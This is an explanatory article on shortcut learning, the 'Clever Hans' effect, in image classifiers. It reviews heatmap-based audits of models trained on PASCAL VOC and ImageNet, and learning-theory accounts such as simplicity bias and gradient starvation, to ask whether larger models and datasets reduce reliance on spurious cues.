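# Does the Clever Hans effect persist in large image classifiers trained on millions of labelled images?

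## Clever Hans, shortcuts and what counts as a large model

In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect occurs when a model gives correct answers by using a cue that accompanies the right answer in its data but is not part of the task. The standard example is an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into classes such as "horse" or "boat", which recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark on many of the horse photographs. That classifier was trained on about ten thousand images. Classifiers are now trained on millions or billions, and they classify photographs unlike their training images much more accurately. Researchers disagree about how much of the effect remains in these larger classifiers.

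### The horse

Hans, a horse, answered questions by tapping a hoof, and in 1904 many people in Berlin believed that his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to read, count and do sums. A commission looked for deliberate trickery and found none. In his 1907 book *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described a test in which von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that nobody present knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer. With large blinders on, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. Pfungst found that the cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. Correct answers given in view of a questioner who knew the answer therefore could not show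 whether Hans was adding or watching heads, however many he gave.

### Why a held-out test misses a shared cue

An image classifier is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It turns the pixels of a photograph into a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm goes through labelled images, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't specify how the label should follow from the pixels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that a model learning to separate waterbirds from landbirds gets only images and labels, with no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

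Developers usually set aside a random part of the collection before training. Accuracy on these held-out images shows whether the model has merely memorised its training images, since memorised answers don't help with new photographs. But because the split is random, the held-out images share the training images' regularities, including the accidental ones.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white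 pixels (moons are smaller). Testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule the network learned.

A bigger test does not help. Write $A(f)$ for the share of images from some source that a rule $f$ labels correctly. If two rules $f$ and $g$ give different answers on only a share $\varepsilon$ of those images, then

$$|A(f) - A(g)| \le \varepsilon.$$

A million extra test images from the same source make the estimate of $A$ more precise but do not change $\varepsilon$. Telling the rules apart requires a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training images and the test images. Accuracy on such shifted test images is called out-of-distribution accuracy, and measuring it serves the same purpose as giving Hans sums whose answers nobody knew.

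Held-out accuracy still provides some evidence about shortcuts. The watermark appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs, according to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). A classifier that relied only on the watermark would have missed the other four fifths, so one with a good score on horses must also have used something else, possibly another cue such as the hurdles of a riding course. Good held-out accuracy therefore limits how much a model can rely on a cue that is often missing, but not how much it can rely on one that is nearly always present.

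### Core and spurious features

For the class "hummingbird", the long bill, wings and plumage are core features, meaning visible properties of the object that the label names. Many training photographs of hummingbirds also show a feeder, which is not part of the bird. If the model uses the feeder to predict "hummingbird", the feeder is a spurious feature. It is a *harmful* spurious feature if the model labels a photograph of a feeder alone "hummingbird", as some classifiers trained on ImageNet do. A Clever Hans model is one that uses a shortcut, which is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when a cue such as the feeder no longer occurs with the class.

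Usage varies between papers. Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it links the label to something irrelevant to the task, and they speak of a shortcut only when a model exploits that correlation. For them, relevance depends on the task. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water behind a duck would be the relevant feature and the duck's bill the spurious one. Texture is harder to classify. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so it is a core feature on the definition above, but Geirhos and colleagues say a network takes a shortcut when it relies on skin texture and ignores shape.

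Whether more data can weaken a correlation depends partly on its origin. Steinmann and colleagues separate correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in collecting the data. Hummingbirds appear with feeders in photographs because they visit feeders, so ten times as many ordinary photographs of hummingbirds will contain roughly ten times as many feeders. The correlation between horses and copyright notices arose because the collectors took their images automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a notice. Drawing on many other sites should make the notices less common in the horse pictures.

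### Encoding a cue, using it, being misled by it

A model *encodes* the feeder if someone can tell from its internal activity whether a feeder is in the picture. Any good general-purpose network probably does this, and would have to if "bird feeder" were one of its classes. A model *uses* the feeder if painting it out of a hummingbird photograph lowers the score for "hummingbird". It is *misled* if the feeder causes a wrong answer, such as when it classifies a sparrow on a feeder as a hummingbird.

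Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the horse classifier used the watermark and whether the watermark could mislead it. Cutting the watermark out of horse photographs weakened the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Neither result implies the other, since a model may lose a little confidence when a cue is removed and still never mistake a car for a horse when the cue is added.

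Using context can be sensible. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, although Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context affects people's judgements much less than those of neural networks. So a heatmap, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction, is at best evidence that the model used a cue. To find out whether the cue misleads the model, someone has to change the image or find a photograph that shows the cue without the object or the object without the cue.

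### From ten thousand images to billions

The main labelled collections differ in size by a factor of several hundred thousand.

| Collection | Images | Classes | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 9,963 | 20 | human annotators |
| ImageNet-1k | about 1.3 million | 1,000 | people checking the results of web searches |
| ImageNet-21k | about 14 million | about 21,000 | people checking the results of web searches |
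| JFT-300M (internal to Google) | about 300 million | about 18,000 | automatic, from web data |
| JFT-3B (internal to Google) | about 3 billion | about 30,000 | partly automatic |
| Instagram images | up to 3.5 billion | up to about 17,000 hashtags | hashtags that users attached |

Label quality also changes with dataset size. ImageNet's labels came from people who looked at the pictures, while Instagram's come from hashtags. Someone who writes #hummingbird may have photographed an empty feeder, hoping a bird would come. A model that answers "hummingbird" for that photo is counted as correct. Billions of images labelled this way could reinforce the shortcut, although one would hope that more data would weaken it.

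Large collections are also harder to inspect. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition overlooked the watermark for many years, although one person could look through that whole collection in a couple of days. JFT is too large for anyone to do that. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, warn that benchmark collections with millions of samples may hold unnoticed biases and artefacts that a model can exploit.

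Most users of a large image collection take a network already trained on it (pretraining) and train it further on images for their own task (fine-tuning). The network can pick up a cue at either stage, so "trained on a billion images" is an incomplete description of a model. In *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network to estimate people's ages from photographs. Heatmaps showed that a broad smile counted as evidence against the over-60 age group. The researchers then added a second round of pretraining, on about 260,000 photographs of celebrities, before fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.0% and the smile no longer counted against old age, but glasses on men had apparently become a cue instead. The published heatmaps cover only a few faces, so this is anecdotal evidence that a model can gain a new shortcut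 even as its training data and accuracy increase.

### Three meanings of scale

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters in a model, the number of images it is trained on, or the variety of those images, that is, the number of different sources and classes they come from. ResNet-50, for years a standard ImageNet classifier, has about 25 million parameters, while ViT-22B, which Google trained in 2023, has about 22 billion. All three kinds of scale tend to grow together, because a laboratory that gathers billions of images also trains a large network on them. Comparing a small old model with a large new one therefore cannot show which kind of growth made the difference.

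There are reasons to expect model size, the number of images and the variety of classes to affect shortcut learning differently. According to Steinmann and colleagues, networks with far more parameters than they need to fit their training data are more prone to shortcuts, partly because they can memorise the few images in which the cue is missing instead of learning the core feature. Adding more images from the same source doesn't weaken the correlation between the cue and the label. Geirhos and colleagues judged in 2020 that opportunities for shortcuts were "by no means disappearing" as datasets grew by orders of magnitude. Adding more varied classes looks more promising. For example, if the dataset gains a "bird feeder" class, training will penalise the answer "hummingbird" for an image of an empty feeder.

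The effect of a network's architecture is easily mistaken for the effect of its size. The network that sorted stars and moons by position connected every pixel to every unit of its first layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, so it could not have taken that shortcut, however many parameters it had.

A deep network trained on ImageNet-1k was considered large in 2012 but is modest by current standards. ImageNet-1k still has over a hundred times as many images as PASCAL VOC, so results from these networks help show whether the effect persists beyond small datasets. Claims about today's largest classifiers, however, need evidence from models trained on ImageNet-21k, JFT or Instagram images.

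### Four questions in one

"Does the effect persist?" runs together four questions that can have different answers.

Large models may learn shortcuts because training rewards any feature that predicts the label. A single confirmed example is enough to show that such shortcuts exist. The argument against this was that a deep network with enough data would learn what objects look like and not need shortcuts. Deep networks had a reputation for being immune to such lapses until the Clever Hans studies, according to a 2019 announcement from the Bernstein Network, a German research network in computational neuroscience.

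How prevalent are these strategies, meaning what share of classes or predictions do they affect? In the same announcement, Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote the Clever Hans studies, called it "quite conceivable" that as many as half of the AI systems then in use relied on them. His guess covered all kinds of AI systems, not just image classifiers. It is just as plausible that the known cases are rare oddities, found because researchers went looking for them.

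A shortcut's strength is how far its cue moves a prediction. The cue may decide the prediction if the model has learned little else about a class, but it may change only uncertain predictions if the model has also learned the core features. Prevalence does not indicate strength. For example, backgrounds might slightly shift the scores of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while one watermark might overturn most predictions in a single class.

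Expectations diverge most on whether large models have fewer shortcuts than small ones, on the same measure. Those who expect fewer can point out that big collections show objects in many more settings, and that models trained on them do better on shifted images, where shortcuts should fail. Those who expect as many or more reply that web collections inherit the correlations of the web and that a larger network can pick up fainter cues. The pessimistic view is still current. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) states that deep networks in general rely mostly on superficial features such as textures.

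The main difficulty is comparing models "on the same measure". If a small model fails when a watermark is pasted in and a large one fails when the background is altered, their failures can't be compared directly. A fair comparison needs the same images, cue and score, on models that differ in one kind of scale at a time. Even then, the result can depend on whether we compare the drop in accuracy or the relative increase in errors. Suppose that removing a cue lowers a large model's accuracy from 90% to 80% and a small model's from 60% to 50%. Both lose ten points, but the large model's errors double while the small model's rise by only a quarter.

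## What heatmap audits found, from ten thousand images to ImageNet

Researchers found many of the best-known shortcuts in image classifiers, including the horse watermark, by examining heatmaps. They compute heatmaps for many predictions and look for the ones that highlight something other than the object. This can expose cues that nobody had thought to test for. Such audits began with the ten thousand photographs of PASCAL VOC and reached ImageNet-1k by 2019.

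### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Several of these audits use layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that researchers have also applied to models trained without class labels. Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below, using learned weights, and the last layer holds a score for every class. Relevance propagation starts from one class's score, such as "horse", and works backwards. It divides the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units one layer further down, and so on until the whole score has been divided among the pixels.

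Write $z_{ij}$ for the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ for the relevance that $j$ has already received. Unit $i$ then gets

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

If $j$ has relevance 3, and two units below it contributed 4 and 2, they receive 2 and 1. Nothing gets lost between layers, so the relevance of all the pixels $p$ adds up to the score $f(x)$ for the image $x$:

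$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

Pixels with positive relevance counted towards "horse" and pixels with negative relevance counted against it.

The heatmap depends on the rule for dividing relevance among pixels, since even putting the entire score on a single pixel would give the correct sum. One rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, while another spreads relevance evenly over a patch. Other methods measure something different. Sensitivity analysis, for instance, marks the pixels where a small change would alter the score most. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with relevance propagation on a network that played the video game Breakout and had learned to dig a tunnel through the side of a brick wall. Relevance gathered on the tunnel as training went on, but the sensitivity maps gave the tunnel no weight. Two reasonable heatmaps of the same network can therefore lead to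 different conclusions about whether it uses a particular feature.

### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

A million heatmaps are too many for a person to read, so Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the heatmaps of one class into groups. A person then has to open only a few from each group. The method shrinks every heatmap to a coarse grid, 20 by 20 in their experiments, and links it to the few heatmaps most similar to it. A group whose heatmaps have many links to each other but few to the rest suggests a separate strategy for recognising the class.

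The "spectral" part counts the groups. Let $W$ be a matrix with a 1 wherever two heatmaps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of each heatmap's number of links. The matrix $L = D - W$ has as many zero eigenvalues as there are completely separate groups. Real groups usually have some links between them, so their eigenvalues are near zero instead, and the number of these small eigenvalues before a sudden jump indicates how many groups there are.

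The horse heatmaps for the classifier that relied on the watermark fell into four groups. The relevance lay on the horse and its rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the watermark in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate out the watermark, because it groups photographs by colour and composition, and the watermark covers few pixels.

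### Two classifiers that score the same on horses

The watermark classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, a strong method before deep networks became dominant. It describes small patches of an image by the directions of their edges, using a formula its designers fixed in advance, and then summarises those descriptions for the whole picture and for seven parts of it. Only the final step, a weighted sum, learns from the class labels. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared this classifier with a deep convolutional network trained first on ImageNet and then on about 11,500 PASCAL VOC photographs.

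The Fisher vector classifier and the network performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks true horses above everything else) of 80.5% and 81.6% respectively, but their heatmaps had little in common. The network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, and its prediction barely changed when the watermark was cut out. Boats showed a similar contrast, as the Fisher vector classifier responded to water in the lower part of the picture while the network responded to the outline of the boat. The Fisher vector classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane", but the network's heatmap still showed evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck.

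The heatmaps also cleared the network of one suspicion. It did particularly well on photographs with hurdles, which would normally suggest that it used them. But those pictures mostly show horses in mid-jump, seen from the front, and the relevance lay on the horse and the rider's knees, with none on the hurdle. (A rider's knees are not part of a horse either.)

The network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes partly by the padding added to their photographs. It accepted only square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph to a square by repeating its outermost pixels. For a plane in flight, this added plain blue strips above and below. Spectral Relevance Analysis picked out a small group of aeroplane heatmaps with strong relevance on those strips. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

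They then checked the finding by changing the padding. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative they tried lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than a random colour did. On photographs of other things, plain strips raised the "aeroplane" score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network therefore used the padding, but the extent of its dependence is less clear, because most of the relevance for this class lay on the planes and the published averages are changes in score rather than counts of wrong answers.

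The horse result does not establish that scale made the difference. The model with over a million extra training photographs ignored the watermark, but the two models also differ in architecture and features, and even their heatmaps come from different division rules. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought the extra data had helped. They argued that PASCAL VOC is small and not very diverse, whereas ImageNet has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a chestnut horse), so the network already had filters for horse shapes before it was trained on PASCAL VOC. But they also blamed the design of the Fisher vector classifier, which keeps separate numbers for each quarter of the picture and so can very easily pick up a watermark that always sits at the bottom left.

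The aeroplane case adds a complication. The padding came in during fine-tuning, and pretraining on ImageNet did not stop the network from learning it.

### Searching a thousand classes

ImageNet-1k has too many classes for anyone to inspect the eigenvalues of each one. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, first posted in 2019 and published in a journal in 2022, automated this inspection for VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014 with about 138 million parameters.

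The researchers also tested a method that doesn't use heatmaps, which looks for training images that cause unusual activity inside the network. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, then trained a network and ranked the aeroplane pictures by how unusual their activity was. The ranking found the patched pictures barely better than chance. When they instead put the patch on pictures of other things and relabelled those "aeroplane", the same method found them perfectly. A natural cue nearly always appears next to the real object, so a picture that contains it doesn't stand out.

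Their own method gives every class a separability score, $\tau$. For a given way of dividing a class's heatmaps into groups, a statistic $R$ compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, and is high when the groups are tight and far apart. The score is the average of $R$ over a set $\mathbb{K}$ of such divisions, with different numbers of groups:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C).$$

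The top class, "laptop", contains a large group of nearly identical pictures. Each is a computer rendering of the same laptop lid from the same angle on a white background, with a different pattern printed on the lid.

Further down the ranking, the researchers found watermarks on photographs of garbage trucks. The cues for cartons were Chinese characters across the middle of the picture, which later researchers tested on much larger models, and a small website watermark in a corner. Many pictures of stoles, a kind of shawl, show them on mannequins, and the relevance was on the mannequins' heads. A group of mountain bike pictures shared a grey border. The cue for swimming trunks was the bare male torso above them.

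The torsos were harder to find than the watermarks. The researchers repeated the analysis on the relevance of units in the network's intermediate layers, where "swimming trunks" separated best at the fourth layer. The two groups that contributed most to the score were harmless sets of similar pictures of swimming trunks. The torsos came third out of 32, so a search that stopped at the most conspicuous group would have missed them.

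To test the ranking, the researchers inspected 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 picked at random. They judged whether each class had a candidate cue, then compared the scores of classes with and without one. Within the top 20, classes with a cue scored higher, but among the random classes and the bottom 20, the order was close to chance. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but a low score does not rule out a cue.

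This check gives limited evidence about how common such cues are. The researchers found cues only sporadically in the random and low-scoring classes, which suggests that blatant artefacts such as watermarks affect a minority of ImageNet classes. But they built the method themselves, and they describe their judgements as subjective. They also looked for patterns that separate some pictures of a class from the others, so a background shared by every picture in a class would not have stood out.

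### Taking a cue away

If a cue drives a model's predictions, the model should behave differently once it stops using the cue. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* describes two ways to remove a cue, together called Class Artifact Compensation.

The augmentative version copies the cue onto training images from every class and continues training. Once Chinese characters appear on images of dogs and teapots as often as on images of cartons, they no longer help predict "carton". In a trial with handwritten digits, the researchers coloured a fifth of the images of one digit. When every test image had that colour, the accuracy of some networks fell from about 99% to about 10%, because they gave the same answer for every image. Further training with the colour spread over all ten digits brought all the networks back close to 99%.

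The results on ImageNet were mixed. The researchers trained VGG-16 further on 100 classes, once with the cue spread over all the classes and once, for comparison, on unchanged images. They then pasted the cue onto every validation image.

| Class and cue | Effect of the cue on the comparison model's accuracy | Gain from spreading the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle: outlines of the pieces | collapse | large, back to about 50% accuracy |
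| Carton: Chinese characters | clear drop | clear |
| Stole: mannequin head | drop | slight |
| Garbage truck: watermark | slight | almost none |
| Carton: website watermark | slight | none visible |
| Stole: rounded picture corners | hardly any | none visible |

The heatmap search found all six cues, but only some of them strongly affected the network's predictions. The garbage truck watermark had high relevance in heatmaps of garbage trucks, and retraining reduced that relevance, yet pasting the watermark onto pictures of other things hardly misled the network. One likely reason is that the pasted watermark had to compete with a fully visible object of another class. High relevance in a heatmap is thus a poor guide to a cue's strength.

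The projective version needs no retraining. It works on the activity of one layer, written as a list of numbers $x$. A simple linear classifier learns to tell images with the cue from images of the same class without it, which yields a direction $v$ (of length one) that stands for the cue. An extra step inside the network then replaces $x$ by

$$h(x) = x - v\,v^{\top}(x - z),$$

where $z$ is the average activity for images without the cue. This sets the amount of "mannequin head" to its usual value for cue-free images and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ alone.

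The researchers added the mannequin-head direction $v$ to the network's fourth-layer activity for every validation image. Scores were scaled so that each image's largest score was 1. The average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, while the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. The projection brought the scores back to 0.87 and 0.11, and it made almost no difference on unchanged images.

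This is somewhat circular, since the same direction is used to add the cue and to remove it. The researchers therefore used heatmaps to check whether $v$ represented the mannequin heads, and at a deeper layer it mostly did. The direction for the rounded corners did not isolate them, because all the pictures with rounded corners also show the same person in the same blue stole, and the direction captured both. The projection also cannot give the network a better feature to use in place of the cue.

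### How many ImageNet classes have a spurious feature

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) came closer to counting Clever Hans cases. They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which means it was trained on images altered slightly to fool it. The units of such a network tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each class, they took the five units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score, measured as a unit's average activity times its weight for the class.

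For each unit, five online workers then looked at the five images that activated it most strongly, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate what it responded to. The workers decided whether the unit was responding to part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

The study covered five features in each of 232 classes, or 1,160 in total. The workers judged 160 of them spurious, about 14%, and 93 classes (40%) had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five were spurious. These shares may not hold for the whole of ImageNet, because Singla and Feizi chose the classes partly because models get them right most or least often. Even for the classes studied, 93 is probably an undercount. Spurious features were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks than higher up, so examining more than five features per class would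 likely have found others.

Five images per unit were too few for a dataset, so the researchers extended each unit's label to the 65 images of the class that activated it most. For the spurious features, a second group of workers compared the images with the highest and lowest activations in each set. They agreed in 152 of 160 cases that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing. The resulting dataset has 52,521 images with the core and spurious regions marked.

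Researchers can use those regions to test any ImageNet model. Singla and Feizi added noise to one region at a time and measured the drop in accuracy. For "drake", a male duck, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the images correctly. Noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is easy to meet because it can compare the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging core one.

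They also compared four ordinary networks, with about 19 to 69 million parameters. In all of them, noise on spurious regions hurt performance about as much as noise on core regions. If larger networks relied less on surroundings, a gap between the two effects should appear as size increases, but none did. Still, the range of sizes is narrow, and the four networks differ in design as well as size. All are ImageNet models, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of adding data.

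The effect of the noise is hard to interpret. Singla and Feizi added noise to regions instead of blacking them out, because blacking out a region produces pictures unlike anything in the training data. They kept the noise weak enough that the water in a picture of a duck still looks like water. A drop in accuracy then shows that disturbing the water affects the prediction, which is not quite the same as showing that the network needs water to recognise a duck.

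### Better-trained and wider networks

A more recent audit replaced the online workers with another model. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collected the image patches that most activate each unit. They fed the patches to Mobile-CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, where a patch of palm leaves lies near the words "palm tree". An auditor can then describe a class's valid and spurious features in words and sort the units by which description they match. An extension of relevance propagation measures how much each unit contributes to the prediction.

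They mainly studied a version of ResNet-50 that was trained for longer and was more accurate on ImageNet than the original. Its units for the class "ox" included some for horns and short rough fur, but also some for carts, palm trees and Indian people, since many ImageNet pictures of oxen show them working in fields. Some units matched no description, and inspecting them by hand revealed another watermark. The unit for this watermark also mattered for the classes "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe".

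To see whether these cues could mislead the network, the researchers generated pictures without an ox (a separate search, with a method called neural PCA, used real photographs). Pictures of only a palm tree, a cart or a person had clearly lower "ox" scores than pictures of real oxen. When the pictures showed a person pulling a cart under palm trees, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. An audit that adds or removes one cue at a time would therefore underestimate the cues' combined effect.

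Dreyer and colleagues then audited 26 more classes and found spurious or background features in use in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This is the highest prevalence of any of the audits, but it also rests on the most lenient standard, which counts a class if any relevant unit matches something other than the object. A network that took some account of an object's surroundings would fail even if it were never misled by them.

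In their results across several popular ImageNet networks, the more accurate networks and those with more units per layer matched the valid descriptions better. This supports the view that larger models rely less on shortcuts, but part of the improvement has little to do with shortcuts. In the older VGG-16, many units respond to several unrelated things at once and so match no description well, valid or spurious. Units in wider networks tend to specialise, which makes them easier to describe. The match with valid features can therefore rise without any change in how much the network uses snow or palm trees.

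In one small example, the better-trained ResNet-50 improved on the original. The original used a unit for mop-like texture to identify both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white corded coat. The better-trained version, which had the same architecture and trained longer on the same images, had learned a separate feature for the dog.

None of these audits reaches the scale of ImageNet-21k or JFT. The largest classifiers are also harder to audit this way because many are vision transformers, a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Dreyer and colleagues had no version of their relevance method for transformers, so they used a coarser map of where each unit was active.

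### What heatmaps miss and who decides

The best test of an audit is a network whose shortcut is known in advance. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* reports such a test, in which Anders, Weber and colleagues trained ten networks, each with a colour planted in a different digit, and ran Spectral Relevance Analysis on all of them. For six digits, the heatmaps of coloured and uncoloured images separated clearly, and five of those six networks misclassified most images when all were coloured. The sixth, for the digit 1, showed comparatively little confusion. The network for the digit 8 often mistook coloured digits for an 8, but the heatmaps did not reveal this. The method therefore came close to a false alarm for one digit and missed the shortcut for another, on a problem far simpler than ImageNet.

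Reliance on colour is difficult to detect with a heatmap, which shows where the evidence is, because a coloured digit has its evidence in the same pixels as a white one. Singla and Feizi expected their method to miss cues with no separate location too, such as gender and race. Heatmaps can be ambiguous even when a cue has its own location. One of theirs covered both a cougar and the wires of its enclosure, and only the exaggerated image showed that the unit responded to the wires.

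Heatmaps can also be deliberately manipulated. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* cites work showing that someone can alter a network to make its heatmaps show almost anything without changing its predictions. This matters little when auditing a public research model that nobody has tried to disguise, but more if a company offers heatmaps as proof that its classifier is sound, or if training rewards a network for heatmaps that look right.

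A person has to decide which of the highlighted features are spurious. The jigsaw cue in the ImageNet experiments was the pattern of interlocking pieces, which is surely what identifies a jigsaw puzzle. It did the most damage of the six cues, but by the definition of a core feature it should not count as a shortcut. The laptop lid is part of a laptop, although a network that learned one particular rendering of it would have learned something too narrow. Anders, Weber and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement has to settle such cases. The counts made by them, by the online workers and by an auditor writing descriptions for SemanticLens all depend on what each person considers spurious, so the 40% of classes in one audit and the 100% in another do not measure the same quantity.

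## What learning theory predicts as models and datasets grow

For image classifiers that no one has yet audited with heatmaps, learning theory gives some reasons to expect shortcuts to weaken as models and datasets grow, and others to expect them to persist. Much depends on whether the added images are more of the same kind or of different kinds, as a made-up example shows.

### A hypothetical watermark on cartons

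Suppose a collection has 1,000 equally common classes, one of them "carton". A watermark appears on 20% of the carton images and on 0.01% of all other images. (Some carton images in ImageNet do carry a watermark, but these numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the watermark alone makes "carton" about 67% likely:

$$P(\text{carton}\mid\text{mark}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.2}{0.001 \times 0.2 + 0.999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.67.$$

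A million such images would include 200 marked cartons and about 100 marked images of other things. Ten million images from the same sources would include about ten times as many of each, so the probability that a marked image shows a carton would stay at 67%. More images can also make the cue easier to learn. A collection of 5,000 images would contain about one marked carton, which is too few for a model to learn the pattern.

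If the collectors add other websites, so that 0.1% of the images in the other classes carry the mark, the probability drops to about 17%. Adding data weakens this cue only if the data is more varied. Even 17% is far above the 0.1% that each class would get without any evidence, so the mark still helps the classifier when a photograph is unclear.

When the photograph is clear, the object alone is enough to identify the class, so an optimal classifier would give the mark no weight. Trained networks often give such cues weight anyway, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

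### Simpler features first

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent (the usual training procedure) to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. If one class always has values above zero and the other below, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in bands as the value increases, the boundary needs one piece for each border between bands.

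*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* proves a result for a network with one hidden layer and two classes. The data contained two features that each predicted the label perfectly, along with many inputs of pure noise. A single threshold on the first feature separated the classes, while the second feature needed two thresholds because the classes alternated across three bands. After a few steps of training, the network classified new examples almost without error, but its weights on the single-threshold feature were roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than those on the banded feature, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The weights on the banded feature had barely moved from their random starting values. The proof also covers very wide networks, so extra width does not remove the bias toward the simpler feature in this setting.

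Shah and colleagues then tested standard image networks on stacked pictures, with a handwritten 0 above every car and a handwritten 1 above every truck. ResNet-50 and three other networks used only the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random left their scores practically unchanged, even though GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. In another experiment, which used synthetic data, a network could reach only 95% accuracy from the simple feature but 100% from any one of the complex features. The networks still used only the simple feature and stopped at about 95%.

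It is unclear how far this carries over to photographs. In the stacked pictures the digit always matched the vehicle, whereas most cartons in the carton example have no watermark. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern holds on other datasets, and hypothesise that spurious features are the simple ones. That is plausible for a blue sky behind an aeroplane, but less so for the Chinese characters on ImageNet's cartons, which are hardly simpler than a box. Their method also needs data whose designers know what the features are. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) supplied a general definition of the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

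### How one feature can starve another

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network learns first. Gradient starvation is one reason the network may never learn the other features as well. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

The mechanism depends on cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in training classifiers. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, let the margin $m$ be the network's score times the label, so that $m$ is positive for a right answer and grows with confidence. The loss on one example, and the size of its pull on the score during training, are

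$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad |\ell'(m)| = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

An image's pull is 0.5 at $m = 0$ and about 0.007 at $m = 5$. So once a cue alone has raised an image's margin to 5, that image pulls about 75 times more weakly than at the start and contributes very little to learning what the object looks like.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a theorem. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of two features in the training data, with $s_1 > s_2$, and let $z_2^*$ be the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training. If the learning of the two features is coupled, then

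$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d s_1^2} < 0,$$

so making the strong feature stronger lowers the final response to the weak one. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its parameters. "Features" here are also mathematical directions in that linear approximation, which need not match anything a person would call a watermark or a carton.

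Their most relevant experiment trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the 162,000 training images. The model's accuracy was 94.6% on average but only 40.4% on its worst group. Adding a penalty on large scores, which keeps each image's influence on training from fading, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%.

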